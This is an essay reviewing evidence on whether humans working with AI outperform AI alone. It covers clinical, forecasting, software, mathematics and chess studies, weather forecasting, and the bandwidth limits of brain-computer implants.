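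Relying more on AI doesn't solve the problem if doctors can't tell its good advice from its bad. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) found that 46 doctors raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6% with a language model's help. When the model was right and the doctor wrong, doctors adopted its answer 34% of the time without a supporting citation and 77% of the time with one. When the model was wrong and the doctor right, the share who resisted its answer fell from 92% without a citation to 35% with one. Citations were thus associated with a larger rise in the adoption of bad advice (57 points) than of good advice (43 points).

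Radiologists, by contrast, gave AI too little weight in a study by Alex Moehring of Purdue University and collaborators, according to Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better*. The AI alone outperformed about three-quarters of the hundreds of radiologists studied, but access to it made no difference to their average performance. They did adjust their assessments in response to the AI, but they forgot that it was often using the same information as they were. Moehring concludes that a slightly weaker AI, trained on information the radiologist hasn't seen, could sometimes make a better partner.

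Pooling the clinical trials doesn't yet settle much. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found only ten suitable peer-reviewed studies. In the two that gave combined scores for diagnosis and treatment, the hybrid scored an average of about 5 points higher than doctors alone, but a new study might find anything from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41. Where studies also tested the AI alone, the hybrid did not consistently beat it.

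### Forecasters who reasoned with the machine

Forecasting suits this kind of test because forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened. Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, asked 77 people in Berkeley, working in teams of three, to estimate the probabilities of events in economics, business and international relations. Some teams had one of four language models, ranging from the small Llama 3.1 to Gemini 3 Pro. Ming measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), here multiplied by 100. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50% to every question scores 25.

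| Forecasters | Number of people | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| People who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| People who used the AI to check a guess they already had | 9 | 31.7 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 3.8 |
| The four models alone, on average | – | 5.5 |
| Prediction market on the same questions | – | 3.5 |

The three groups with AI had an average error of about 13.6, slightly better than people alone and far worse than the models. The people who mostly adopted the AI's answer had an error of 10.4, worse than even the weakest model's 7.1, so they evidently were not simply copying it. This result is hard to reconcile with the dominance argument.

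The most encouraging result for hybrids comes from the nine people who reasoned back and forth. They did better than any of the four models, the best of which scored 4.6, and they stood out for curiosity, intellectual humility and the ability to take another person's perspective. But Ming grouped people afterwards by how they had worked, so the study can't show that reasoning this way made them more accurate. Their advantage over the models' average could be due to chance, and because people worked in teams, the nine forecasters may amount to as few as three independent cases. Ming calls the study a pilot and is preparing a larger one.

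Studies of crowds give the hybrid advantage a little more support. Averaged forecasts from many language models can match a panel of human volunteers who each forecast once, but *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) found that their error was about twice that of a live prediction market, where people keep trading on new information. People collectively seem to have information that these models lack. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes two earlier experiments that used this information. In one, language models became 17% to 28% more accurate after being given the median human forecast. In the other, Abels and Lenaerts found that mixed groups of 2 to 16 members beat both all-human and all-machine groups. The second result shows synergy, but among crowds rather than between one person and one machine.

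### Software and research

Three-way comparisons are much harder to find in software. The best-known trial, by Becker and colleagues, compared developers with and without AI but did not test AI alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that it involved 16 highly experienced developers working on projects they knew well. They took 19% longer with the AI tools of early 2025, so there was no human uplift. According to *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), the developers believed that AI had made them 20% faster. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time cleaning up its code. The agent in the trial had limited abilities and worked interactively, so the result is weak evidence about agents that can now carry out a long task by themselves. The gap between belief and result probably remains more relevant,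 and it is a reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much AI helps them.

The same review describes a study in which Kumar and colleagues watched 19 developers work with an agent. The main obstacle was that the agent lacked unwritten knowledge about the project. A person can supply this knowledge, which even a better model may lack, at least until someone writes it down.

In research, the human contribution can also run short because AI produces material faster than people can evaluate it. *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026) describes a pilot where this happened to teams that had to produce an empirical paper using Claude, ChatGPT and other assistants. Each person also worked in private sessions with an AI, so colleagues lost track of what the others had done. The pilot had no comparison group, so it can't show whether AI helped or hurt, but it points to a problem that experiments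 on single users miss.

### Changing who does what

If people are bad at checking finished answers, dividing the work differently might restore synergy. The 2024 meta-analysis could hardly test this, because only three of its experiments assigned the person and the machine separate parts of the task in advance. In the 2026 survey, hybrids that split the work did better, relative to the better of the person or machine alone, than hybrids that didn't. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a lead for further experiments, because they tested many such factors and the experiments also differed in other ways.

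*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trial of a new way for people to work with AI. In the trial, 1,600 people played a game about containing wildfires. At each step, an AI trained on the game removed some of the possible actions, and the person chose from the rest. A second algorithm learned how many actions to leave. People with this help did about 30% better than people alone and just over 2% better than the AI alone.

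The gain over the AI is small, but it occurred in a game where the AI was much better than unaided players, and the meta-analysis found that hybrids did worse than the AI alone in such cases. The override condition suggests that limiting people to a list of reasonable actions helps because they have fewer chances to replace a good action with a bad one, but can still improve on the AI's first choice.

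A stock control experiment found a larger gain without such a restriction. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), a standard ordering algorithm made a recommendation, a language model worked from it, and a person made the final decision. This hybrid averaged 0.534, a synergy of about 10% over the 0.484 scored by the better of two shorter chains, one without the language model and one without the person. The experiment covered only three sets of demand figures, so it is hard to know how widely the result applies.

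Another possibility is to let people advise and the machine decide. *Human AI Collaboration Lifts Diagnostic Decisions* reports that Lam and colleagues found that pooled suggestions from doctors improved language models' diagnoses of complex cases. The earlier experiment in which models saw the median human forecast worked the same way. People still contributed in both cases, but the usual arrangement, in which a person is in charge of a tool, was reversed.

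Ming tried making the AI less helpful by giving a separate group of 30 people a small model that responded with questions instead of answers. About 30% of them reasoned back and forth with it, compared with 21% in the main study, and their error was 4.2. But those who would otherwise have adopted the AI's answer did no better than people without AI, and users rated the experience at 1 or 2 out of 10. Few people seem likely to choose such an assistant when one that gives answers is available.

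### Would practice and longer tasks rescue the hybrid?

The main objection to this evidence is that short laboratory tasks with untrained users understate what hybrids can do. Most of these people were new to the system and had only minutes for each problem. Some of the evidence supports the objection. Crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants in the 2026 survey, Wu's doctors barely talked to their assistant, and Everett and colleagues achieved a gain of 7 to 10 points with a model that had produced almost no gain for Goh's doctors.

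However, more time doesn't seem to be enough to produce synergy. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), beginners worked on complex biology problems for up to 13 hours, far longer than a typical laboratory experiment. Those with language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts without AI on three of the four tests where a comparison was possible. But the models alone often did better than the beginners using them.

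Heavier use didn't help either, in the studies that measured it. The number of messages that Wu's doctors sent did not predict how well they did. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial in a physical laboratory, where beginners who used language models more did no better than those who used them less. A chatbot can't handle test tubes, so any hybrid that completes the work beats the AI alone, and the only open question is whether AI helps people do better than they would without it. The trial found no such benefit on its main outcome, a sequence of tasks that few people in either group finished, though those with AI got further through the procedures.

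None of these studies trained people for months with one system. Such training might well bring hybrids closer to the machine's score, as the new workflow did in the trial by Everett and colleagues. But to beat that score, people would have to get better at catching the machine's wrong answers, and a stronger model gives fewer of them.

A more accurate AI also gives people less reason to look for its errors. Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School points out that when an AI is nearly always right, a worker can expect a careful check to find nothing, so an employer has to pay more and more to keep the checks careful, even as they become less useful. For tasks with clear right answers, this reply seems stronger than the objection. It is weaker for long projects in which people choose the problem, the method and the direction, because almost none of the trials cover such projects.

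### Two attacks on the equations of fluid flow

In late 2026 mathematicians and AI agents produced a rare example of such a project. It concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. One of the Millennium Prize problems, which are famous problems in mathematics, asks whether a smooth flow governed by these equations can "blow up", with part of the fluid reaching infinite speed in a finite time. The problem allows a smooth outside force to act on the fluid, but most experts leave the force out when they write down the equations, as Scientific American explains. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had realised that the force might help solve the problem.

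About a year before the breakthrough, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster took up their approach with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, using Anthropic's language models. Progress was slow until August 15, when they proved that the simpler Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction, blow up under a smooth force. They announced this in September. About 12 hours later, according to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI announced a blowup for the Navier–Stokes equations, also with a force. OpenAI said that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours and that computer verification took another 17 hours.

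At that point AI alone appeared to have overtaken people working with AI. Then on November 20 Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up with no outside force, and with Matei Coiculescu they did the same for the Euler equations. The mathematician Terence Tao described both results that month in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity*. He had already named removing the force as a further goal in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term* in September.

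The two sides dispute the credit for the first Navier–Stokes result. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reports Buckmaster's view that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI acknowledges that it started after hearing a rumour about the pair, but denies having seen their work. It also says that Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool over the preceding two months could not have influenced its model.

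These cases can't show which way of working is better, because the hybrid and the agents proved different theorems. The hybrid's November proof also came after OpenAI's result was public and with two more months of work, and nobody gave a team of agents the same problem, starting point and budget. The agents' work may not count as the work of machines alone, since people chose the target after hearing that others were making progress, and the idea of using the force came from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. There is also no result from people working alone to compare with.

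Another difficulty is that these two efforts are famous because they succeeded. A fair comparison would include the hybrids and teams of agents that failed. Even in OpenAI's own run, more than half of the output was on other problems.

The ranking would also depend on what counts as success. Tao warned in a series of posts on September 3, collected in eChai's *The Navier-Stokes Week AI* (2026), that a company could solve a problem like this one with enormous computing power while keeping the process private. Mathematics would then gain almost nothing from the solution. Finishing in 88 hours is an extraordinary result for machines if the goal is only a correct proof, but a score for each proof would leave out much of what a human partner might contribute to methods that other mathematicians can understand and build on.

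## What happened to human-computer teams in chess?

Chess has the longest record of hybrids competing against machines, and people often cite it as a field where the hybrid period has already ended. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match. A year later Kasparov launched Advanced Chess, the computer-assisted format that Munkittrick cited as evidence for hybrids. In the first match, held in León, Spain, in June 1998, he and Veselin Topalov both used the program Fritz 5 and drew 3–3. *The Rise and Fall*, a history of these events, concludes that León proved people and computers together could reach a level that neither could reach alone. The match couldn't prove that, because both players had a computer and no computer played alone.

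### Freestyle tournaments

In freestyle chess tournaments, people, chess programs (called engines) and any mixture of the two could compete against each other. Players called the mixed teams centaurs. The PAL Group of Abu Dhabi and the German magazine *Computer-Schach und Spiele* ran eight of these tournaments, known as PAL/CSS, from 2005 to 2008. Two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won the first, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov's often-repeated conclusion, which *AI in Chess* (2026) quotes, was that a weak player who worked well with machines could beat a strong computer, or a strong player who worked with machines less well.

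People did less well in the second tournament. *Zor-Champ wins Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2006) reported that a team relying on Hydra, a program running on special hardware, came first. Vasik Rajlich, an International Master, came second with his own engine, Rybka, and Rybka playing without him came third. The organisers then planned to give players more time, so that people could contribute more against the pure engines. So even in 2006, the hybrid's lead depended partly on how long a person had to think.

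People in these teams usually left calculation to the engines. They prepared openings, decided which lines to search more deeply and chose between engines that recommended different moves. They could also study their opponents. *Portrait of Alvin Alcala* describes how Alcala, a leading freestyle player, prepared an opening for a particular automated opponent because engines are predictable.

### Rating the moves instead of the results

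Tournament results depend on who meets whom, so the computer scientist Kenneth Regan and several collaborators rated players by the quality of their moves. Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, developed the method, and Regan (2014), in *Computer and Human Preference Divergences at Chess*, sets out the steps:

1. An engine gives each available move a value, measured in hundredths of a pawn.
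2. A model uses these values to estimate how likely a player is to choose each move. Two numbers describe the player: sensitivity and competence.
3. The researchers adjust those two numbers until the model fits the moves that the player actually made.
4. They apply the fitted model to a standard set of 8,316 positions and convert its score to an Elo rating, the usual scale for chess players.

The method gives little credit for finding the only good move in a position, because the model predicts that most strong players will find it. A player rated 100 Elo points above an opponent should score about 64%, counting a draw as half a point. The best human players are rated a little above 2800.

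*Human and Computer Preferences at Chess* (Regan, Biswas and Zhou, 2014) applied the method to three PAL/CSS finals and to games between leading engines of the same period. It also rated engines from a 2013 championship.

| Players | Games | Rating | Plausible range | Rating without moves after the 60th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrids, 2007–08 | 129 | 3106 | 3078–3133 | 3112 |
| Engines alone, 2007–08 | 84 | 2985 | 2954–3016 | 3056 |
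| Engines alone, 2013 | 90 | 3083 | 3062–3105 | 3096 |

The hybrids led engines of their own time by 121 points, which corresponds to an expected score of about 67%. This is the best statistical evidence of synergy in chess, but the size of the lead is uncertain. Engines playing alone often continued well past move 60, while hybrids seldom did. Leaving out those late moves cuts the lead to 56 points, or an expected score of about 58%.

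The engine used to judge the moves also matters. These ratings came from Rybka 3, and many of the hybrids had used earlier versions of Rybka, which could have made their moves look better than they were. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, Regan repeated the comparison with a different engine, Stockfish 4. Hybrids took 85 of the top 100 places for how often they played the engine's first choice, but slightly fewer than half of the top places for average error. Regan and colleagues found that hybrids steered towards positions with fewer good moves, where the engine's first choice is easier to find, which may explain part of their lead on the first measure.

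Regan and colleagues wrote that the hybrids' advantage "does not survive to today". Their main evidence was the 2013 row of the table, where engines alone nearly matched the hybrids of 2007–08. But those hybrids used older engines, and a person working with a 2013 engine might still have improved on it. A new freestyle tournament in 2014 provided a better test. In the researchers' preliminary analysis, hybrids still played in the more forcing style but no longer made better moves than engines of the time did alone.

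### Later freestyle events

The results of that tournament were more favorable to the hybrids. Nickel (2014), in *The Freestyle Battle 2014*, counted 96 games between hybrids and engines in the first 18 of 29 rounds. Hybrids won 24, lost 13 and drew 59, a score of about 56%. They played White, and so moved first, more often than the engines did, and correcting for this lowers their score to about 54%. If the two sides were equally strong, a split at least as uneven as 24 to 13 would still occur about one time in ten.

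Both findings can be true, because a hybrid that prepares a trap for a predictable opponent can win more games without playing better moves on average. This advantage would shrink if engines varied their play.

Nickel's figures also suggest that more powerful hardware could replace the human. A private engine called Cryptic, running on unusually powerful computers, played 30 of the 96 games against the hybrids, winning four, losing four and drawing 22. Against the other engines combined, the hybrids won 20 games and lost nine. The sample is small, and Cryptic's software also differed from that of the other engines. Still, comparisons between hybrids and engines alone should consider how much processing power the money spent on the human would buy.

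Nickel also listed ways people made a team worse. They entered moves wrongly, misread the analysis and used up time operating the software. In one game, a player had a winning attack but traded into a drawn ending because several engines rated the attack as no better than a draw. The opponent's engine had found the winning move while the player was still thinking. The player's mistake was to trust the engines, but overruling them more often would have led to other mistakes.

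By 2017 the gap had almost disappeared. In the forum thread *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*, a competitor who posts as Ozymandias compiled ratings for a large freestyle event, correcting for mouse slips and lost connections. After 20 rounds, the top two entrants with more than one game were engines, rated 2600 and 2594, and the next three were hybrids, rated between 2587 and 2589. These ratings compare entrants within the event and are not on Regan's scale. Ozymandias believed that a hybrid still played slightly better than an engine, but wrote in another thread, *$20,000 ICUC*, that the choice had become "more a question of style than one of strength".

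### Edwards and the correspondence title

Freestyle players had an hour or two for a game. Correspondence players can spend days on one move, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows them to use engines. If people can still improve on an engine's play, the improvement should show up in correspondence games.

Jon Edwards, an American, won the 32nd world correspondence chess championship, which ran from 2020 to 2022. In *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship*, Edwards (2023) describes two servers that together could evaluate nearly 100 million positions a second, but he insists that even they were not good enough to choose his moves.

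Edwards's best example is a 2017 game against Evgeny Lobanov, then the Russian correspondence champion. On move 12, Edwards played a bishop move that seemed to lose a piece. Engines rejected it even after days of analysis, because they stopped analyzing the line before reaching a second bishop move, four turns later, that sacrificed the bishop and won by force. When Edwards entered the moves up to the sacrifice and restarted the analysis, the engines rated the position as winning. He knew what to look for because he had written a book about that sacrifice. The override condition calls for this kind of correction. The engine also helped by confirming the idea, so Edwards didn't have to rely on his own certainty.

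Edwards is much less confident about newer engines. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), he explains that engines once relied mainly on searching enormous numbers of moves. Programs such as Leela and Stockfish 16 now use neural networks, which learn from examples how to judge a position. He writes that this changed everything, and that people's main remaining hope may be slow manoeuvring in positions where the pawns are locked together. The benefits of a plan in these positions can be dozens of moves away, too far ahead for an engine's search to reach.

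Edwards tried this in the world final against Sergey Osipov. He wanted to force one of Osipov's pawns to advance, step by step, until it left Osipov's position open to attack. It took 37 moves to bring the pawn halfway. He believed he could force the next step, but it would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules allow a draw after 50. He chose another plan and drew, so the game doesn't show whether his original plan was sound, though it may have been. Later, on the podcast Back in America, he still argued that people outplay engines in such positions.

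The final's results give even less support to the idea that human judgement decided the title. The 17 players drew 119 of their 136 games. Thirteen of the 17 decisive games were losses by Steffen Bock, who seems to have forfeited nearly all his games, according to The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022). Four of the 120 games between the other players were decisive, and The Spectator counted only one of them as an ordinary win.

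Edwards won two games, one against Bock and one after an opponent apparently entered the wrong move. He finished level with three other players on 9 points out of 16 and took the title on a tie-break, by 68.25 to 68. If the opponent had entered the right move and drawn, Edwards would have finished half a point behind. He admits that he was lucky.

The next final had even fewer wins at first. In *ICCF World Championship 33 Final*, a forum thread, Jouni Uski counted 55 draws by late November 2023. A month later there were nine wins, but officials probably awarded most or all of them because one finalist, Aleksandr Dronov, had died in the meantime. Another contributor pointed to a qualifying event in which every game had been drawn except one still in progress. Edwards notes that strong events now regularly end without a win.

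Hans Berliner won the fifth world correspondence chess championship, long before strong engines, with 12 more wins than losses, while Edwards won the 32nd with two more.

### How draws hide skill

The pattern in these finals is an example of a task ceiling. Most experts believe that chess is a draw if both sides play perfectly, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, two players who never make a losing mistake will always draw, even if one understands the game much better than the other.

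Suppose a hybrid makes a losing mistake in 5% of its games and an engine alone in 10%, and all their other games are draws. The hybrid scores 52.5%, and a match of about 240 games would probably be enough to show that it is better, because the expected lead at that length is twice the typical random error. If both become ten times more reliable, the hybrid loses 0.5% of its games and the engine 1%. The hybrid still makes half as many losing mistakes, but it scores only 50.25%, and the match would need about 2,400 games, compared with 136 in an entire world final.

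A high draw rate could mean that the person adds nothing, or that the person adds something that no longer changes the result. People often confuse these two explanations. A draw also doesn't prove that both sides played perfectly, because many small errors in chess don't affect the result. In 2015, *Depth of Satisficing*, a blog post about Regan's research, already described engine play as "arguably measurably close to perfection". Engines have become much stronger since then, which leaves even less for a person to correct.

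Organisers of engine tournaments faced the same problem and partly solved it. The Top Chess Engine Championship starts its games from risky, unbalanced positions, so a small difference in skill is more likely to decide the result. Correspondence finals start from the normal position, where a well-prepared player can play for a known draw.

### Did the hybrid period end?

Popular accounts usually say that human-computer teams lost their advantage, and give a date. *AI in Chess* puts the "centaur era" between 1998 and about 2014. The economist Tyler Cowen helped to spread this view. Business Insider's *Humans Are On The Verge Of Losing One Of Their Last Big Advantages* reported his argument that hybrids were generally better in 2008 but were losing their edge. In Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024), Cowen noted that choosing between engines had become useful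 again because they now work on different principles. This choice was one of the person's main jobs in 2007, but a program now makes it.

The evidence that hybrids lost their advantage in 2014 is thin. They outscored engines in that year's main tournament, though perhaps by luck, and the move analysis that found no advantage was preliminary. The record fits a gradual decline better. At freestyle speeds, hybrids had a measurable lead in 2007–08, a doubtful one in 2014 and almost none by 2017.

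Correspondence chess can't show whether a human with an engine beats an engine alone, because every serious competitor is a hybrid. Edwards's title shows only that he did better than other people with engines. He dismisses as fantasy the claim that anyone running Stockfish on a laptop could draw with correspondence players, and he challenges people who believe this to prove it. That would be a useful experiment, but it would also compare a laptop with his servers. He attributes the recent poor results of Russian teams mainly to sanctions that kept them from buying powerful computers, which suggests that hardware matters a great deal even among experts.

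The dominance argument applies to chess too, since a person can always play the engine's move. But it guarantees only a tie with the engine, and only if the person never mistypes. When one game in a hundred is decisive, a few clerical errors can outweigh everything a person adds. The outcome in chess therefore looks most like the solved-task reading of the forecast, in which hybrids and engines converge on the same result. If hybrids now do slightly worse, the likely reasons are clerical errors and lost time, but nobody has measured the gap.

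### The match that would settle it

A good test would give both sides the same engines, hardware, opening files and time. A person could overrule the engines on one side, while a program would choose between them automatically on the other. Without that program, the person would get credit for choosing between engines, which software can now do. An earlier experiment, *Can A GM And Rybka Beat Stockfish?*, paired a grandmaster with an older engine against a newer one, so it couldn't separate the grandmaster's contribution from the difference between the engines.

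The openings should be unbalanced, and each pair of opponents should play every opening once from each side. Ozymandias suggested choosing the openings by public lottery before each round, from a set too large for anyone to prepare in full. This would stop a hybrid from winning through a trap prepared months earlier. If preparation is part of the human contribution being tested, a separate match could allow it.

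The match would need at least hundreds of games, and probably thousands if draws remained common. The organisers should record every move on which the person overruled the engines, then check those moves with much deeper analysis. This would show whether people's changes helped more than they hurt, even if most games were drawn. The organisers should also ask players to confirm each move, and report any remaining slips separately.

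A third side should be an engine playing alone with more computing power, bought with the money the person's time would have cost. If the hybrid beat the equal-hardware engine but lost to this one, human help would still improve play, but by less than spending the same money on computing power. The match should be played at both freestyle and correspondence speeds, because a person who has no time to help in two hours may find something in two weeks.

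### Chess and weather forecasting

Weather forecasters, like chess players, have worked with steadily improving computers for decades. Nate Silver's 2012 book *The Signal and the Noise* reports US National Weather Service figures showing that the agency's forecasters improved on the computer's rain forecasts by about 25% and on its temperature forecasts by about 10%. These margins had stayed fairly constant even as the computers improved. In chess, the margin was shrinking towards zero over roughly the same period.

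One reason may be that a weather forecast has no equivalent of a draw. A forecast wrong by one degree scores better than one wrong by two, so small improvements remain visible. Tiny errors in measuring the atmosphere grow until a detailed forecast becomes worthless after about two weeks, but forecasts within that limit still have errors to correct.

A weather model also has less complete information than a chess engine, which has the whole position and all the rules. The model works from scattered measurements and divides the atmosphere into blocks that can be larger than a valley, so a forecaster who knows that fog collects in that valley can correct the forecast. Local knowledge is therefore a plausible reason for forecasters and models to make different errors, which a hybrid needs them to do.

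Weather forecasting shares some features with chess. Both give a clear score, so anyone can measure the machine alone, and in both, software can take over the job of combining several machines' answers. When a forecaster makes the same local correction every winter, it leaves a record that a program can learn from. Silver's figures predate the machine-learning models that now beat traditional weather simulations on many measures, so they can't show how much forecasters add today. A person's contribution is easier to see in forecasting because there is no low ceiling on performance, but a machine can still learn to make the same contribution.

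## Can brain implants let people keep up?

In nearly all the hybrids described so far, the person communicated with the machine through a screen and a keyboard or mouse. Elon Musk, who founded the implant company Neuralink, argues that this slow link holds people back and a brain-computer interface could speed it up. An implant might move information between a person and a machine more quickly, or it might make the person better at thinking, and supporters often don't distinguish between the two. Current implants move information, mostly for people who can't use their hands.

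### From a brain signal to a typed letter

Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) describes an implant that lets people type by trying to move their fingers. It works in four steps:

1. Surgeons place electrodes in a part of the brain that controls movement.
2. The person tries to press the keys of an ordinary keyboard. Their fingers may not move, but the neurons that would have moved them still fire.
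3. The electrodes pick up this activity, and a program called a decoder works out which letter the person was trying to type. It needs as few as 30 practice sentences to learn a user's signals.
4. A language model corrects the letters, because some words are much more likely than others to come next.

Two people used the system at home, one with a spinal cord injury and the other with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells that control voluntary movement. The faster user reached 110 characters, or 22 words, a minute and got 1.6% of words wrong.

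Neuralink's implant also reads attempted movements. Vance's *The Merge* describes how, in January 2024, a surgeon removed a circular piece of skull from the first recipient, Noland Arbaugh, and a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex. The device has 1,024 electrodes, according to Blackwell's *21 People Have Brain Chips* (2026).

In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Matt Angle uses a speed camera to explain why an implant needs so much hardware to produce a few letters a second. A licence plate has only a few characters, but the camera needs a sharp picture of the car to read them. Angle runs Paradromics, which makes implants with many electrodes, so he has a commercial interest in this argument, but the comparison is fair.

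Writing to the brain is harder than reading from it. A decoder only has to find a pattern of brain activity that reliably goes with a movement, and the user can see the result on a screen and adjust. To write, a device has to create a pattern that the brain will experience as a sight or use as a memory. Neuralink's planned vision implant, Blindsight, would turn a camera's images into electrical pulses and deliver them to the visual cortex, and the user would see spots of light. On December 3, 2026, Musk said that the first human implantation was coming soon (zhangguanghua, 2026, *Elon Musk Says First Neuralink Blindsight Implant Is Coming Soon*).

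Earlier implants sent signals to the eye. The neuroscientists Zheng and Meister (2024) report in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that after decades of work, everyone who had received one was still legally blind, and the main companies had gone out of business.

The brain can, however, learn to use a new kind of input, although much more slowly than a computer loads a file. *Brain-machine interfaces as a challenge to the "moment of singularity"* (Kennedy, 2014) describes experiments in which electrodes gave monkeys artificial sensations. The monkeys didn't understand these sensations at first, but they learned to, and then they learned new tasks faster.

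Skills may be even harder to write into the brain. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, gives the example of copying a pattern of brain activity from a pianist to another person. The pattern would have to suit the second person's hands, muscle control, senses and way of correcting mistakes. Jiang thinks stimulation might speed up practice but not replace it, and leaves open whether a device could write plain facts.

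### What implants can do in late 2026

Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reported that Neuralink had 21 participants in January 2026. By November, the company had more than 30. That month, the US Food and Drug Administration allowed it to start a pivotal trial, a late-stage study that can support an application to sell a device. Silverman notes in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the implant remains experimental.

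The number of participants has grown more slowly than one might expect from Musk's plans. At the end of 2025 he announced "high-volume production" and a move to almost fully automated surgery in 2026. A competitor's chief executive told The Debrief that she took high volume to mean hundreds of implants a year, rising towards the low thousands.

Neuralink's participants have typed at up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements, and the company is aiming for 140 words a minute in a trial for people who have lost their speech. One participant scored more than 10 bits per second at moving a cursor within his first week. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* reported about 5 to 6 bits per second for an ordinary mouse and less than 0.5 for the Brainfingers interface, but the tests differed, so the scores can't show that the implant beats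 a mouse.

These trials measure how well people with paralysis can communicate and control devices. They don't test whether an implant would help a healthy person reason or remember better. One participant, a medical student, uses his implant for up to 17 hours a day to study and annotate papers. The implant helps him a great deal, but it does so by letting him use a computer, which his classmates can already do. According to Contrary Research, Neuralink plans to explore implants for enhancement only after the technology has matured and proved safe.

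### The case for a faster link

"You just can't communicate through your fingers," Musk said in 2018. "It's just too slow." He said Neuralink's long-term purpose was to create a high-bandwidth interface, one that carries a lot of information per second, so that people could live in symbiosis with AI.

Musk has also described a closer link with AI than a fast connection. He imagined AI as a third layer of the mind, added to the cortex and the older limbic system, which is involved in hunger and emotion. People say "I'm hungry" rather than "my limbic system is hungry", and in the same way, someone with the third layer would experience the AI's ideas as their own. The blogger niplav quotes this account in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment* (2021).

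The neuroscientist Christof Koch called for a "crash program" to develop brain technologies that would let people keep up with AI. He thought magnetic stimulation from outside the skull would be too weak, because real enhancement requires recording and controlling individual neurons. Koch hoped that implants would eventually let people acquire facts and skills without effort, and even join several brains into one mind.

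Kennedy, who also develops implants, made the boldest forecast. He argued that people with total memory, unlimited calculation and instant communication might stay ahead of intelligent computers for longer, or permanently. He acknowledged that nobody knew how a brain would absorb so much information. He thought the information would probably have to stay in outside computers, and people might look it up much as they use a search engine.

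An article in The Conversation points out that the exchange could also benefit the machine, since people could help where algorithms are weak, such as in decisions that depend on context. This is the usual argument for hybrids, applied to a faster connection between person and machine.

### Counting the bits

If the link is the bottleneck, people should have much more to communicate than their fingers can express. Information theory, which measures information in bits, gives a way to check this. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

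Take someone typing 60 words a minute, or one word a second. An average word has about five characters, and each character of ordinary English carries about one bit:

1 word/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 5 bits/s

If all 26 letters were equally likely, each would carry 4.7 bits. The real figure is much lower because a reader can often guess the next letter. *Considerations on Classical and Quantum Bits* gives a range of 1.0 to 1.5 bits per letter, which would put this typist at 5 to 7.5 bits per second.

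The table applies the same sum, at one bit per character, to the speeds of implants and of people without them.

| Method | Words per minute | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Typing implant described by Brown University | 22 | 1.8 |
| Neuralink's fastest reported typing | 40 | 3.3 |
| Ordinary typing | 60 | 5.0 |
| Speech implant, 2023 | 62 | 5.2 |
| Expert typing | 120 | 10.0 |
| Neuralink's target | 140 | 11.7 |
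| Speech at a comfortable pace for listeners | 160 | 13.3 |

Even Neuralink's target speed is slower than talking. Reaching it would transform life for someone who can't speak, but a healthy person can already enter words faster by dictating.

Zheng and Meister argue that faster hardware would make little difference to healthy people, because nearly all human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second. They estimate this rate from how many different actions a person could have taken in a given time, ignoring differences that don't matter to the task, such as how hard a typist hits a key.

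Some of their best examples come from competitions. A Rubik's cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so memorising one means taking in about 65 bits. A champion who solved the cube blindfolded first studied it for about 5.5 seconds, taking in about 12 bits per second. A memory champion who studied a shuffled deck of cards for 12.74 seconds took in 226 bits, or about 18 bits per second. The record for memorising strings of zeros and ones is equivalent to only 5 bits per second.

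By the same accounting, the senses collect about a billion bits per second, or 100 million times as much. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, and suggest that he use a telephone instead.

### Is the limit the link or the brain?

The blindfolded cube is useful evidence because it separates taking in information from moving the hands. The champion spent more than two-fifths of his 12.78 seconds looking at the cube. If slow fingers were the main limit, he should have needed only a glance. Zheng and Meister also point to chess grandmasters, who consider possible moves one at a time even though examining several at once would give them a huge advantage. An implant that only sent moves to the board faster wouldn't let them do that.

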